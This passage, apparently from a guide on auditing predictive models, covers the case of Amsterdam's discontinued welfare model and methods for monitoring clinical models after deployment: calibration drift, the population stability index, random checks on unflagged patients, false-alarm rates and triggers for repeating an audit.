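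The decision to stop seems right to me only because the pass mark required it. A city that promises to deploy a model only if it doesn't discriminate can't continue after an inconclusive test. The decision doesn't show that the caseworkers are fairer than the model.

*Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for the model in the Algorithm Register, lists the model as out of use. The entry was last changed in September 2025, but it still includes the city's claim, made before the pilot, that the model treats groups more equally than caseworkers do on almost all sensitive traits.

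### Degradation that a ranking score misses

Hospitals have found slower kinds of failure. *Validation is not enough*, a study of several clinical AI systems after release, tracked both calibration and AUC, the ranking measure introduced earlier. It found that calibration got worse first and by more, while AUC stayed acceptable for long periods.

This can happen because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a model correctly predicts risks of 10%, 20% and 40% for three groups of patients. A year later, the true risks are 5%, 10% and 20%. The order is the same, so AUC needn't change, but a clinic that tests everyone with a predicted risk of 20% or more is now testing people whose true risk is 10%.

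The study also found that missing inputs, late data and changes in which inputs were available tracked the loss of calibration more closely than changes in the patients did, and often came before it. These associations don't prove that bad data caused the decline, but a clinic can monitor them as warning signs with little effort.

*Validation, Calibration and Transparency, More than Accuracy*, a review of models that predict antibiotic resistance, describes a well-conducted study in which AUC fell from above 0.93 to about 0.77 on external data. Only one study in the review measured drift as new results came in, and it found some drift. The review sensibly concludes that if no one has monitored a model, people should describe it as unmonitored rather than stable.

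### What the clinic can track without outcomes

True outcomes often arrive late. A lender may wait two years to learn whether a borrower defaults. Until then, auditors can monitor the model's inputs, its outputs and what users do with them. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* suggests tracking missing data, the number of alerts and how often staff override the model, among other signals.

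A common measure of changing inputs is the population stability index. It divides an input into bands and adds up, over all the bands,

(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

If the share of patients under 40 falls from 30% to 20%, the share over 65 rises from 30% to 40%, and the share aged 40 to 65 stays at 40%, the population stability index is about 0.07. A common rule of thumb is to ignore values below 0.1.

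Such measures correlate only weakly with actual losses in performance, according to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), so they are a poor substitute for outcomes. If the laboratory starts rounding its results differently, the index may jump even though no diagnosis changes. Conversely, if a new form of the disease left the usual blood values normal, the model could miss every case while the inputs looked fine. In *FMMO* (2026), a detector that checked one input at a time missed a subtle shift in age that raised the model's false positive rate.

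Other tools estimate accuracy from the model's confidence. If that confidence averages 90% over 1,000 predictions, the estimate is 900 correct predictions. This method works only while the model is calibrated, and calibration was the first thing to fail in the hospital study.

The clinic might therefore combine several signals, with limits like these invented ones:

| Signal | How often | Alarm | First response |
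|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or late blood values | Daily | Twice the usual rate | Check the laboratory's data |
| Predictions on 500 stored cases | Daily | Any change | Find out what the vendor changed |
| Share of women and of men flagged | Weekly | Outside the range of the past year | Compare the mix of patients |
| Doctors' overrides | Monthly | Half or double the usual rate | Review 50 decisions |
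| Time and electricity per patient | Monthly | Above the pass mark | Check the hardware and software |
| Ill patients missed, from random checks | Quarterly | Interval for the share flagged reaches below 80% | Have doctors screen patients too |

A fall in overrides needs as much attention as a rise, since it may mean that doctors have stopped thinking about the predictions.

### Outcomes seen only for selected people

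The random checks in the last row provide information that waiting longer can't. If only flagged patients get a confirming test, the clinic learns how many flags were wrong but not which patients the model missed. Retraining on those results makes the problem worse, because the new model learns only from patients the old one flagged. Smart Check's training data had this problem from the start, because it came entirely from past investigations.

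Suppose the model flags 2,000 of 10,000 patients, and tests confirm that 1,600 of them are ill. The clinic then tests 400 of the other 8,000 at random and finds 10 ill. Each of the 400 represents 20 patients, so the model probably missed about 200 ill patients. That means it flagged about 1,600 of 1,800, or 89%. Because the sample found only 10 cases, the 95% interval is wide, from roughly 82% to 94%. The whole interval is above the clinic's 80% minimum, but 10 cases are too few for precise estimates for women and men separately.

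A random welfare investigation is a much larger imposition than an extra blood test, so a city should use the mildest check that can reveal a mistake. After Amsterdam dropped the model, it announced a trial of random checks in a 2024 letter to the council, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*. The trial would add these to the checks prompted by suspicion, to see whether bias affects whom the city's staff investigate.

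### Alarms and the 22-month wait

Frequent checks produce false alarms. Ten metrics tested every month, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, will raise about six a year when nothing is wrong. Requiring two bad months in a row cuts that to about one every three years if the months are independent, but delays every real alarm by a month. Rao and colleagues list the best frequency for checks as an open question. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* finds that American and European regulators urge monitoring but don't specify how to detect a decline.

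The main problem with small differences between groups is how long they take to detect. A group with 50 real positives a month needs about 22 months to reach the roughly 1,090 that the earlier calculation requires for a five-point gap. By then, the model will have missed about 55 ill people in that group whom it would have flagged without the gap. A 10-point gap takes about six months to detect and a 20-point gap less than two, so statistical alarms are useful for catching sudden failures but slow to catch modest unfairness.

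Complaints and case reviews can fill some of that time, if staff record them properly. Amsterdam reported in its letter that it received 301 complaints from 2021 to 2023 about how welfare officials treated people. The city didn't sort them further, and only four complaints since 2020 had the word "discrimination" in their description. Discrimination may have been rare, people may not have reported it, or clerks may have described it in other words. The clinic could do better by recording the type of complaint and, with consent, the patient's group, and by having a doctor review every missed illness within a week.

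Staff also need to know in advance what they must do when an alarm goes off. *Emerging technologies for early risk stratification and precision management* recommends starting with the smallest repair, which shifts or stretches all the scores to match recent outcomes, and retraining the model only if that fails. Even the small repair can change who crosses the threshold, so the clinic has to check the decisions for each group again.

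There is little evidence on how well these monitoring methods work in practice. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources, 78 of which presented a monitoring method or tool. Of those, 45 included no formal evaluation, 24 reported tests offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine reported tests on a live system. The clinic should therefore test its own alarms, for example by feeding the monitoring system a copy of last month's data with a tenth of the blood values deleted.

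### When to repeat the whole audit

Some events justify a full retest without waiting for an alarm:

- a new model version, or a changed prompt or tool
- retraining or compression
- a new hospital, patient group or purpose
- a serious harm that the first audit didn't test for
- an alarm that nobody can explain within a month
- a fixed date, such as a year after the last audit

If only the hardware changes, the shorter retest described earlier is usually enough. For a hosted model, the contract should require the vendor to announce updates and keep the old version available while the clinic tests the new one.

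The repeat audit needs recent cases as well as the original ones. If Model K gives the same answers on last year's patients, the clinic knows that the system hasn't changed, but it still has to check how well the model works for current patients.
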